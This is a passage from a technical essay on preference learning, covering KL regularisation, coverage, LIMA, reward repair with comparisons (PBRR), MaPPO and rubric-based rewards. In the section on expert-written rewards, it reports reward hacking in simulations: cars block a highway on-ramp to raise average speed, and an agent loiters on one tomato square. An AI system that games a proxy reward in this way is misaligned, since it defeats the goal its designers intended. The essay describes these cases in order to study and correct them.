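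Developers could choose a small $\beta$, but this weakens the penalty, which also limits the damage from errors in the reward model. A weak penalty also reduces variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the penalty's strength helps determine the target distribution itself, which tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak. Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which there is no penalty and the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect.

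### How far the Bayesian reading goes

Unlike the Gaussian priors in the previous section, this prior doesn't count for less as labels accumulate. More labels make the estimate of $r$ more accurate, but the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ keeps its full weight as long as $\beta$ stays fixed. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ordinary answer would still be 37 times as likely as the best one even after a million doctors' votes. A team with plenty of trustworthy labels therefore has a reason to lower $\beta$ by hand.

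The Bayesian interpretation is looser than the algebra behind it. Nobody observes that an answer is "acceptable", and the developer chooses $\beta$, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian calculation the noise in the data would determine how strongly to update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings like $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence with Bayesian updating holds only once training has converged, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at the same divergence.

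Still, the formula gives the right intuition about which answers are cheap to promote.

### Coverage

In the example, the rewards were known, but developers have to estimate them from comparisons. If doctors compare pairs of answers drawn from the reference model, the best answer appears in about one pair in 500. Estimating its advantage with a standard error of 0.25, half the size of the gap, takes about 68 comparisons that include it, or about 34,000 in total. At the $21 per label estimated earlier for doctors, this would cost over $700,000 for a single prompt. A real reward model also learns from other prompts whose answers have similar features, which lowers the cost, but rewards for rare answers are still the most expensive to estimate.

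The technical term for this is coverage, meaning how much probability the reference model gives to the answers that training should end up with. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the optimal policy and under the reference model:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

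A large $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ means poor coverage. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 129. It can never exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, which is 148 here, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. According to a result cited in the paper, online DPO (DPO repeated on the policy's own fresh answers) needs at least on the order of $\min(C_{\mathrm{cov}}, e^{R_{\max}/\beta})$ pieces of feedback in the worst case.

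Methods that seek out unfamiliar answers can escape this. One of them needs feedback on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ however poor the coverage is, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. But Foster and colleagues prove that coverage still sets a minimum on computation, because any algorithm must draw at least about $\min(C_{\mathrm{cov}}, e^{R_{\max}/\beta})$ samples from the model. Their algorithm uses data efficiently by doing extra sampling from the reference model, which is a good trade when the feedback comes from doctors. Like the sparsity results in the previous section, the proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

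Coverage also improves during training if the developers keep collecting labels. Suppose a first batch of comparisons gets the policy halfway, so that it acts on a reward gap of 0.25 instead of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 1.2%. It now appears in one pair in 42, so the next batch is about 12 times as informative about it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this effect in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In the worst case, a learner that sees only pairs from the reference model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target policy, while online DPO needs $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is their own feature-based measure of coverage. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $100C$ against $2.3C$, ignoring constant factors. This fits the tenfold saving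 that Asghari and colleagues found with labels on fresh outputs. But each batch has to contain at least about $C$ labels, so a team with a poor reference model needs many labels before the faster learning begins.

Ordinary DPO also makes weaker use of the prior, because its loss depends only on the answers in a fixed dataset. If raters compared answers A and B, the loss constrains the ratio of their probabilities but leaves the policy free to move probability to an answer C that nobody looked at. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail to reach the optimal policy unless the reference model gives reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might give. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this only for policies close to the reference model, because it measures divergence from that model on the policy's own outputs. The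 paper also reports that a hybrid that adds this measurement to DPO beat plain DPO at summarising Reddit posts.

### Choosing a model with good coverage

It would be convenient if a lower pretraining loss always meant better coverage, but it doesn't. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for a model $\hat\pi$ relative to a distribution $\pi$ of answers:

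$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

Coverage is measured by the share of answers drawn from a distribution $\pi$ that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer than $\pi$ does. If $\pi$ consists of good answers, a small share is necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model produces $N$ answers and a judge keeps the best. On a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the model's divergence from the training data kept falling. The usual loss is an average over all text, whereas coverage depends on how badly the model underrates its rarest good answers. A team choosing between base models for a small labelling project should therefore sample many answers from each and check how often a good one appears.

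Long answers are hard because every step must be right. If an answer takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a fully correct answer comes up about once in a million attempts. Someone who checks only finished answers may never see a correct one, while checking every step takes about two attempts per step, or 40 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt. When only the finished answer earns a reward, the number of reward checks grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the base model's probability of the correct answer. If the model does barely better than chance, this number can grow exponentially with the answer's length, but it grows only linearly when each step earns a reward.

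### LIMA and the thousand examples

The best-known evidence that a pretrained model can need little further training comes from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without using preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and lightly edited 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

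Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained partly with RLHF. DaVinci003 started from a different pretrained model, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. LIMA also beat a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

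The smaller experiments provide stronger evidence. LIMA was first trained without multi-turn conversations, and about 45% of its replies in test conversations were excellent. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, 76% were excellent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. It's hard to believe that the model learned to converse from 30 examples. With a smaller model, training on 16 times as many examples from one source didn't improve the replies, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

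LIMA did worse where the right response depended on judgment. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 among them with malicious intent. When one user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA recommended an antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues also say LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that writing training examples like LIMA's takes a great deal of effort.

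LIMA's thousand examples also contain more human input than a thousand comparisons would. They total about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of carefully chosen text, while each comparison carries at most one bit. The experiment shows that a good prior lets some training work with few examples, but it doesn't measure how many comparisons the prior replaces.

### What later studies found

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising long after the first thousand examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) responds that the hypothesis must specify a target level of performance. It defines a task's complexity for a given pretrained model as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with access to the model's weights. The program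 can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on it.

Some of these limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model's score to 72% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. With an empty prompt, the pretrained models in the study scored between 3% and 30%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small image, raised Olmo3's score to 78%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. The last gains can require far larger programs than the first. The smallest model, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score.

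At the 0.36 bits per label estimated earlier, raters would have to make at least 12,000 comparisons to supply 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, and more than 3 million to supply 1.2 million bits. This conversion is rough, since shorter programs may exist. But it suggests that when people can write down examples of what they want, it is better to start by collecting a few good examples than many comparisons.

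The kind of task matters too. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from shallow changes, which it defines as changes to the model's final layer. These changes alone were enough to make the answers safe and non-toxic, but not to match the fine-tuned model on mathematics or on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues dispute the definition, because knowledge can be present in a model without being readable from its last layer.

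Whether a small subset works better than the full dataset also depends on how bad the full dataset is. *RAISE* (2025) reports that on Tulu3, a high-quality collection of instructions, no method of picking the best 1% of examples matched training on everything. With 5%, two methods did slightly better than full training. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derive conditions on data quality and quantity under which a small curated set beats the full one.

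Reinforcement learning on mathematics shows most directly what training adds, because a program can check the answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved 24% of them with one attempt, 60% with four and all 29 within 64. Training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. However, a longer run did modestly improve reasoning, and accuracy rose from 30% to 41% after an apparent plateau.

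*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning let a model solve more problems within 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Training on problems that were too easy added nothing, and the model never earned a reward on ones that were too hard.

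### Specialist subjects

How much a specialist project can rely on the pretrained model depends on what the model lacks. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes three situations. In the "amplification" regime, the model sometimes produces complete good answers. In the "composition-limited" regime, it has all the component skills but almost never combines them into a full answer. In the "acquisition-limited" regime, it lacks some of the skills themselves. In Qu's tests of three small models on artificial tasks, models that performed every component reliably still failed to improve under reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of combining the components was enough to get learning started.

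Pretrained models seem to already have most of the knowledge they need in some specialist subjects. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) reports a training method that used only 100 randomly chosen examples and recovered 90% to 98% of the accuracy of full supervised training on three specialist benchmarks. Using all the available examples added 3 to 5 percentage points, which the paper attributes mainly to extra domain knowledge, but somewhat reduced general ability. However, subjects with public benchmarks probably also have a lot of public text. A hospital's internal protocols or a laboratory's unpublished methods would be a harder test.

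Before hiring dozens of specialists, a team can check whether the model already produces good answers. It can sample many answers to each of several typical prompts and ask one specialist to look for a good one. If none of 64 answers to a prompt is good, the model's success rate on that prompt is probably below 5%, though not necessarily zero. The specialist can then test the required skills separately, for example by asking the model to interpret a lab value, list a drug's interactions and calculate a dose.

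Comparisons are worth buying if the pretrained model regularly produces good answers. If it produces only the parts of good answers, specialists' time is better spent writing complete answers or marking individual steps. Fine-tuning on the written answers creates a new reference model, and the reweighting formula shows how much this can help. Raising a good answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred changes its odds as much as adding $9.2\beta$ to its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, that is 4.6, as large as the reward gap between two answers when 99% of people prefer one of them.

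If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, it needs specialist text, usually through further pretraining. Chen and colleagues think good coverage on a task is unlikely unless the pretraining data reasonably cover it. Comparisons are a poor substitute because each carries little information. Identifying the correct dose among 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits, or at least 28 comparisons at 0.36 bits each, whereas a textbook states it in one sentence.

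## Reward functions written by experts and corrected with comparisons

A specialist can sometimes specify a goal more easily by writing it as a formula than by teaching it through comparisons. A traffic engineer who wants self-driving cars to keep a highway flowing might reward them for the average speed of all vehicles. Such a formula is a proxy for what people want, and training tends to exploit any difference between the two. In a simulator used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, so that no one could join the highway and the traffic already on it moved fast.

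The engineer could rewrite the formula and retrain the cars until they drive as intended, but this is slow and takes some skill in reinforcement learning. The engineer could instead keep the formula and use comparisons only to correct its mistakes.

### Keeping the formula and learning the difference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

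$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The proxy stays fixed, and the correction $g$ is a neural network that starts at zero. This form can represent any true reward because $g$ can correct any error in the expert's proxy. The expert supplies a single formula and, unlike the specialist with the Gaussian prior, doesn't have to state their confidence in it.

In each round, the developers train a policy on the current reward. They record runs of that policy and of a reference policy, which might be an older controller or one trained on a handful of human demonstrations. People then compare one run of each kind, and the developers refit $g$ to all the comparisons collected so far. In the first round, people therefore see behaviour that exploits the proxy's loopholes next to ordinary behaviour.

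Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) use the same sum for robots in *Residual Reward Models*. They start from the earlier Gaussian prior and replace its mean $\mu$ with the expert's formula, so the penalty is on the squared size of the correction. For a button-pressing task, they took a reward learned from demonstrations. Success stalled at 20% when they fine-tuned this reward on comparisons, but reached 100% when they kept it fixed and learned a correction to it.

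The implementation replaces the penalty with a hard limit. It scales the proxy to a standard deviation of 1 and restricts the correction to values between −1 and 1, so comparisons can change the gap between two states by at most 2. If a loophole scores 3 standard deviations higher than proper behaviour, comparisons can't close the gap, however many are collected.

### Which behaviour to blame

When people reject what the proxy recommends, it isn't obvious how to change the reward. Suppose the proxy assigns a reward of 6 to blocking the ramp, 4 to the reference policy's clumsy merging, and 5 to smooth merging, which neither policy has tried. The true rewards are 3, 4 and 5, respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people will then choose clumsy merging over blocking 73% of the time, because its true reward is higher by 1.

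To match that share, the correction has to change the difference between the two rewards by 3. It can raise the reward for clumsy merging to 7, lower the reward for blocking to 3, or do some of each. These options fit the comparisons equally well but lead to different policies. If the reward for clumsy merging rises to 7, or to 5.5 with the change split evenly, the next policy merges clumsily and never tries smooth merging. If the reward for blocking falls to 3 instead, smooth merging has the highest reward, and the next policy tries it.

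PBRR's loss favours lowering the rejected behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a run and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along it, with later steps counting slightly less. $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks the same way as the person did, and $\mathcal{D}^-$ contains the rest. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second keeps the correction near zero on both runs for pairs in $\mathcal{D}^+$. The third discourages raising the reward of the chosen run $\tau_w$, so the correction lowers the reward of the rejected run instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards usually fail by overrating something,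 for instance because the designer didn't foresee a bug or misjudged how small rewards add up.

This assumption can be false, so it loses weight as data accumulate. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ equal 10 divided by the number of pairs in $\mathcal{D}^+$, so they fall from 1 at 10 such pairs to 0.01 at 1,000, and the comparisons can then outweigh the assumption. Because the weights fall only as people agree with the proxy on more pairs, the assumption keeps its influence longest when people nearly always contradict the proxy.

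Sorting pairs into $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$ also relies on individual labels. A rater who picks the blocked ramp by mistake puts that pair in $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the loss preserves the loophole. If raters are right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for summaries, about 16% of the pairs that expose a loophole would end up in $\mathcal{D}^+$.

### Results on four benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which the hand-written reward is known to go wrong.

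| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round | PBRR against learning from scratch, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | A sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered | 361 | Much better |
| Highway traffic | Average speed rewards blocking the ramp | 361 | About equal |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 | Much better |
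| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 | Much better |

In the three tasks other than traffic, PBRR was also well ahead of every other method after two rounds, and it beat each of them by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. No method significantly overtook it after the first round in any task. Each result is an average of three training runs. The researchers report that PBRR needed "substantially fewer preferences" than the alternatives, but they don't give a single ratio for the difference.

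When the reward function was learned from scratch, performance also rose and fell as comparisons were added. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned reward function gave reward for entering any square with a tomato, because people always preferred runs that visited more of them. The agent therefore stayed on one tomato square, even though only the first visit waters a plant.

PBRR still worked when the researchers relaxed some of its assumptions. With a proxy that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes, it needed more comparisons but still reached nearly optimal performance. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one changed little, which suggests that the reference runs mainly need to differ from the proxy's. In the insulin task, however, performance eventually fell when the researchers trained on the repaired reward for much longer than they had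 during the repair.

The simulator drew each label from the true reward, and no people took part, because collecting so many labels from experts would have cost too much. At the $21 per label estimated earlier for doctors, two rounds of the pandemic task would cost about $260,000. As with ranked outputs, the comparisons contain less information than their number suggests. The 6,241 pairs in one pandemic round come from only 158 runs, and a complete ranking of 158 runs contains at most about 930 bits of information. An expert could probably rank the runs in far less time than judging every pair would take.

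### What the theorems guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a bound on regret for one variant of PBRR. Regret is the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with using the best policy throughout. The bound grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

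This variant tracks every policy that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy if that pair is nearly as informative as the most informative pair available. Otherwise, it uses the most informative pair.

The bound matches that of an earlier method that learns from scratch, apart from a constant factor of at least 1, and doesn't depend on the proxy's quality. The theorem therefore limits how much harm a bad proxy can do in the long run, but doesn't show that a good one saves any labels. It also doesn't cover the experiments, which omitted the check on informativeness because finding all the policies that could still be best is intractable when the reward is a neural network.

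A second theorem shows that when PBRR runs without this check, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free labels, but the simulated labels included random errors. Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, PBRR can stop too early. Suppose that after one repair the policy finds a behaviour better than the reference policy's, but an even better one has a lower proxy reward. Every new comparison then agrees with the proxy, so the loss doesn't change the reward and the policy never tries the better behaviour.

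### Knowing the shape of a reward

An expert who can't write a formula for the reward may still know something about its structure. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) uses this kind of knowledge in an early method called PRIOR. A comparison of two runs doesn't show which moments decided it, so many reward functions fit the same choices. PRIOR narrows them down by assuming that a few states in each run matter most.

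PRIOR finds the important states with two small models. One predicts the end of a run from its earlier states, and the states it relies on most count as important. The other predicts which run the teacher chose, and its gradients show which states influenced the prediction. PRIOR then adds terms to the preference loss that push the reward to concentrate on these states. The terms are soft constraints, so strong evidence from comparisons can outweigh them. The expert supplies the symbols, such as "at the top edge", that the two models use to describe each state.

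The test was an 8-by-8 grid on which an agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to recover a suitable reward and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE, the method it built on, needed 96. A program that never made mistakes supplied the labels. One of the eight symbols was "at the bottom right corner", which is the goal, so the symbols gave PRIOR part of the answer. PRIOR could still reach the goal without the symbols, but it recovered the reward less well.

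A further experiment suggests that a much simpler hint could have been enough for someone who only needs the policy. When Verma and Metcalf required all rewards to be negative, so that every step was penalized, PEBBLE also learned the optimal policy from 40 comparisons, though PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one.

The saving carried over to harder tasks. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, removed the symbols but still rewarded states that help to predict the rest of the run. On simulated robot-arm tasks, their method reached 80% success with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed.

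### Adding a reward model's scores to DPO

All these experiments involve control tasks, where a formula can refer to speeds and positions. It is hard to write a formula for a good medical answer, and experts more often put their criteria into words. But a team fine-tuning a language model may have access to a reward model that someone else has already trained. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, use the scores from such a model as prior knowledge in DPO. With $h_\theta$ again standing for the reward that the current policy implies, their loss is

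$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \Delta_i\, h_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big), \qquad \Delta_i = r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})$$

The scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1. When $\Delta_i$ is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When $\Delta_i$ is small, training pushes the rejected answer's probability down only weakly. In one example, a printer produces 17 pages a minute and the user asks how long 200 pages will take. Both answers correctly give 12 minutes and score 0.95 and 0.91, so $\Delta_i$ is 0.04. At the start of training, the downward push on the rejected answer is 4% of what it would be under DPO.

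This matters because DPO only trains the model to widen the gap between the two answers, which it can do by making both less likely. In the printer example, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. DPO made both answers less likely in 76% of held-out pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.1, compared with 23% for MaPPO.

The name stands for maximum a posteriori preference optimisation, meaning a search for the most probable reward given both a prior and the data. Lan and colleagues derive the loss by adding the negative logarithm of a "prior probability" to the DPO loss:

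$$p = \frac{e^{h_w} + e^{h_l}}{e^{h_w} + e^{\Delta h_l}}$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. This quantity exceeds 1 whenever $h_l$ is positive and $\Delta$ is below 1, so it isn't always a probability. The Gaussian prior pulls the estimate towards an expected gap and loses influence as labels accumulate. In MaPPO, by contrast, $\Delta_i$ keeps its full effect on its pair, and a near-tie still pushes up the chosen answer. RPO, a method from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 project, is closer to the Gaussian prior because it trains the policy's implied reward gap to match the reward model's.

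In Lan and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, Qwen2.5-7B won 32.0% of the time after DPO, 32.8% after RPO and 38.2% after MaPPO. Mistral-7B won 18.2% of the time after DPO and 30.6% after MaPPO. Five human raters per prompt also compared the Qwen model's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the majority preferred MaPPO to DPO on 59.4% of them. In a similar head-to-head comparison, GPT-4.1 preferred MaPPO only 52.9% of the time.

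The preference labels used for training in these experiments came from a reward model rather than people, so none of the experiments tested MaPPO with scarce human labels. For each prompt in the public UltraFeedback collection, the language model wrote eight answers. The reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. The same scores also supplied $\Delta_i$. The experiments show that using the size of a score gap as well as its sign helps, but they don't measure how many human labels this saves.

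Some of the gain may not depend on prior knowledge. In a version that collects fresh answers during training, a much weaker reward model still improved Qwen by 2.0 points and Llama-3-8B by 4.5, compared with 5.3 and 3.2 for the usual reward model. A constant multiplier below 1 would also weaken the push on rejected answers, and it requires no knowledge of which pairs are close.

A team with a few hundred expert labels could let the experts choose the winners and take $\Delta_i$ from an existing reward model. But if the reward model scored the expert's rejected answer higher, $\Delta_i$ would be negative, and the loss would raise that answer's probability. Setting negative values to zero avoids this, but then the loss no longer lowers the probability of the answers that the reward model overrates. PBRR instead concentrates its corrections on these disagreements between the experts and the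 reward model.

### Is the correction simpler than the reward?

PBRR and residual reward models assume that a formula's mistakes are easier to learn than the whole reward. The earlier $k\log(d/k)$ rule, for rewards in which only $k$ of $d$ features matter, gives a rough way to check this if $k$ instead counts the features whose weights the expert got wrong.

Suppose a traffic simulator tracks 1,000 features, and the true reward depends on 41 of them. An engineer's formula has the right weights for 40 but leaves out the number of cars stuck on the ramp. The value of $k\log(d/k)$ is about 131 for learning the whole reward and about 6.9 for learning the correction, which involves one feature. Repairing the formula would therefore take roughly a nineteenth as many comparisons as learning the reward from scratch, ignoring constant factors.

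Now suppose the engineer writes 40 terms about speeds, gaps and lane changes, but travellers care only about arrival time, near misses and noise, none of which the formula contains. Learning those three terms from scratch gives a figure of about 17. Correcting the formula means cancelling 40 terms and adding three, which gives about 135, so it would take nearly eight times as many comparisons as learning from scratch.

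If all 40 weights in the formula are slightly off, the correction involves as many features as the reward, so sparsity doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. The formula can still help if its errors are small enough to meet the break-even condition.

The benchmarks only partly follow this pattern. Repair had a clear advantage in the pandemic task, where the formula omits one penalty, and in the tomato task, where it overrates one square. In the traffic task, learning from scratch did equally well, perhaps because the correction has to replace one simple quantity with another, the average commute time. The insulin task doesn't fit the pattern, because repair won even though the formula puts money first and the true reward measures health. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that broad exploration teaches little there, since many possible treatments harm the patient. If so, PBRR's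 advantage may come from comparing more useful runs.

Their test of Cao and colleagues' method also suggests that a simple correction isn't enough. The method adds a correction to the same proxy, but it compares the trained policy's runs with one another. In the tomato task, the policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Runs that watered more of those three were always preferred, so the correction made that path more attractive, and the policy never explored the rest of the grid. The method had worked well on robots, probably because the proxies in those tasks already led the policy most of the way to the goal.

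To get a first idea of which case it faces, a team can train on the formula and ask an expert to watch a few dozen runs. If most of the expert's complaints concern one behaviour, the formula is probably worth repairing. If the expert complains about something different in nearly every run, the expert should rewrite the formula before the team collects comparisons.

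## Rubrics and written explanations of values

Specialists can usually describe a good answer even when they can't define it with a formula. Doctors reviewing an assistant's answer about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets might want it to warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and to suggest asking a pharmacist. Researchers call a written list of such criteria a rubric. During training, a language model checks each answer against the rubric, and the results become the reward.

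A rubric or written explanation can reduce the number of labels needed because it states directly what matters in an answer. In the earlier example, raters had to make at least 500 comparisons to show which 20 of a model's 4,096 features they cared about. A specialist could write down 20 criteria in an afternoon. This only works if the grader interprets each criterion correctly and can recognise whether an answer meets it.

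### Rubrics that people write

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compute the reward from the criteria an answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight the rubric's writer gave the criterion, which is negative for faults. Suppose the doctors give 8 points for the blood-pressure warning, 4 for mentioning the pharmacist and −6 for suggesting a dose above the limit on the packet. An answer with the warning and the pharmacist scores 12/12, or 1. An answer with the warning and the excessive dose scores 2/12, or about 0.17.

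People wrote a separate rubric for every prompt in this study, with about 10 criteria for each of 1,500 everyday prompts and 18 for each of 1,864 problems in mathematics and science. If an expert took two minutes per criterion and charged $250 an hour, the 33,554 criteria for the mathematics and science problems would cost about $280,000, more than the earlier estimate for 10,000 comparisons by doctors.

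Rezaei and colleagues trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward and scored the results against human-written rubrics for new prompts.

| Reward used in training | Score on everyday prompts | Score on expert problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.4 | 33.6 |
| An AI judge's overall score, without a rubric | 58.8 | 36.7 |
| Rubrics written by an AI model | 58.8 | 37.1 |
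| Rubrics written by people | 61.0 | 39.2 |

AI-written rubrics hardly improved on having no rubric, and human-written ones added about two points. The test somewhat favours human-written rubrics, since people wrote its scoring criteria in the same way. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with known answers, the two kinds of rubric did about equally well (36.2% for human-written and 36.6% for AI-written).

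### Extracting a rubric from 70 comparisons

One way to get a rubric with fewer resources is to infer it from a few comparisons. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) does this with Auto-Rubric, a method that involves no training. A language model reads a prompt, two answers and the human label, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. It then judges the same pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

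The first proposed criteria reproduced the label for 86% of human-labelled pairs, and the final ones for 96%. The higher figure is slightly worrying because, if the raters were right 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for summaries, the model found criteria to justify a mistaken label for about 12 pairs in every 100.

The next step is to discard criteria that repeat one another. Another model converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm adds criteria one at a time to make the following quantity as large as possible:

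$$\mathcal{C}(R) = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E_R^\top E_R\right)$$

The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings of the chosen criteria, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.5. This "coding rate" measures the volume that the embeddings span. Adding a criterion whose embedding points in a new direction increases it, while adding a paraphrase of an existing criterion leaves it unchanged or lowers it.

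Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten and stopped after 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the source data, when two batches in a row had added too little. The model then sorted the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, coverage, and faithfulness to the narrative and context.

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks that test whether a judge or reward model picks the better answer.

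| Judge or reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a rubric | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with a rubric from 70 human-labelled pairs | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with a rubric from AI-labelled pairs | 84.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained from Qwen3-8B | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, strongest version, trained from Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their judge beat a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, which they describe as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But people labelled only a small part of those pairs. If the Skywork models used about 100,000 human labels, as estimated earlier, the reduction in human labels is closer to 1,400-fold. The strongest Skywork model is also 6.3 points more accurate than the judge with the rubric, so a large dataset can still give higher accuracy than the rubric does.

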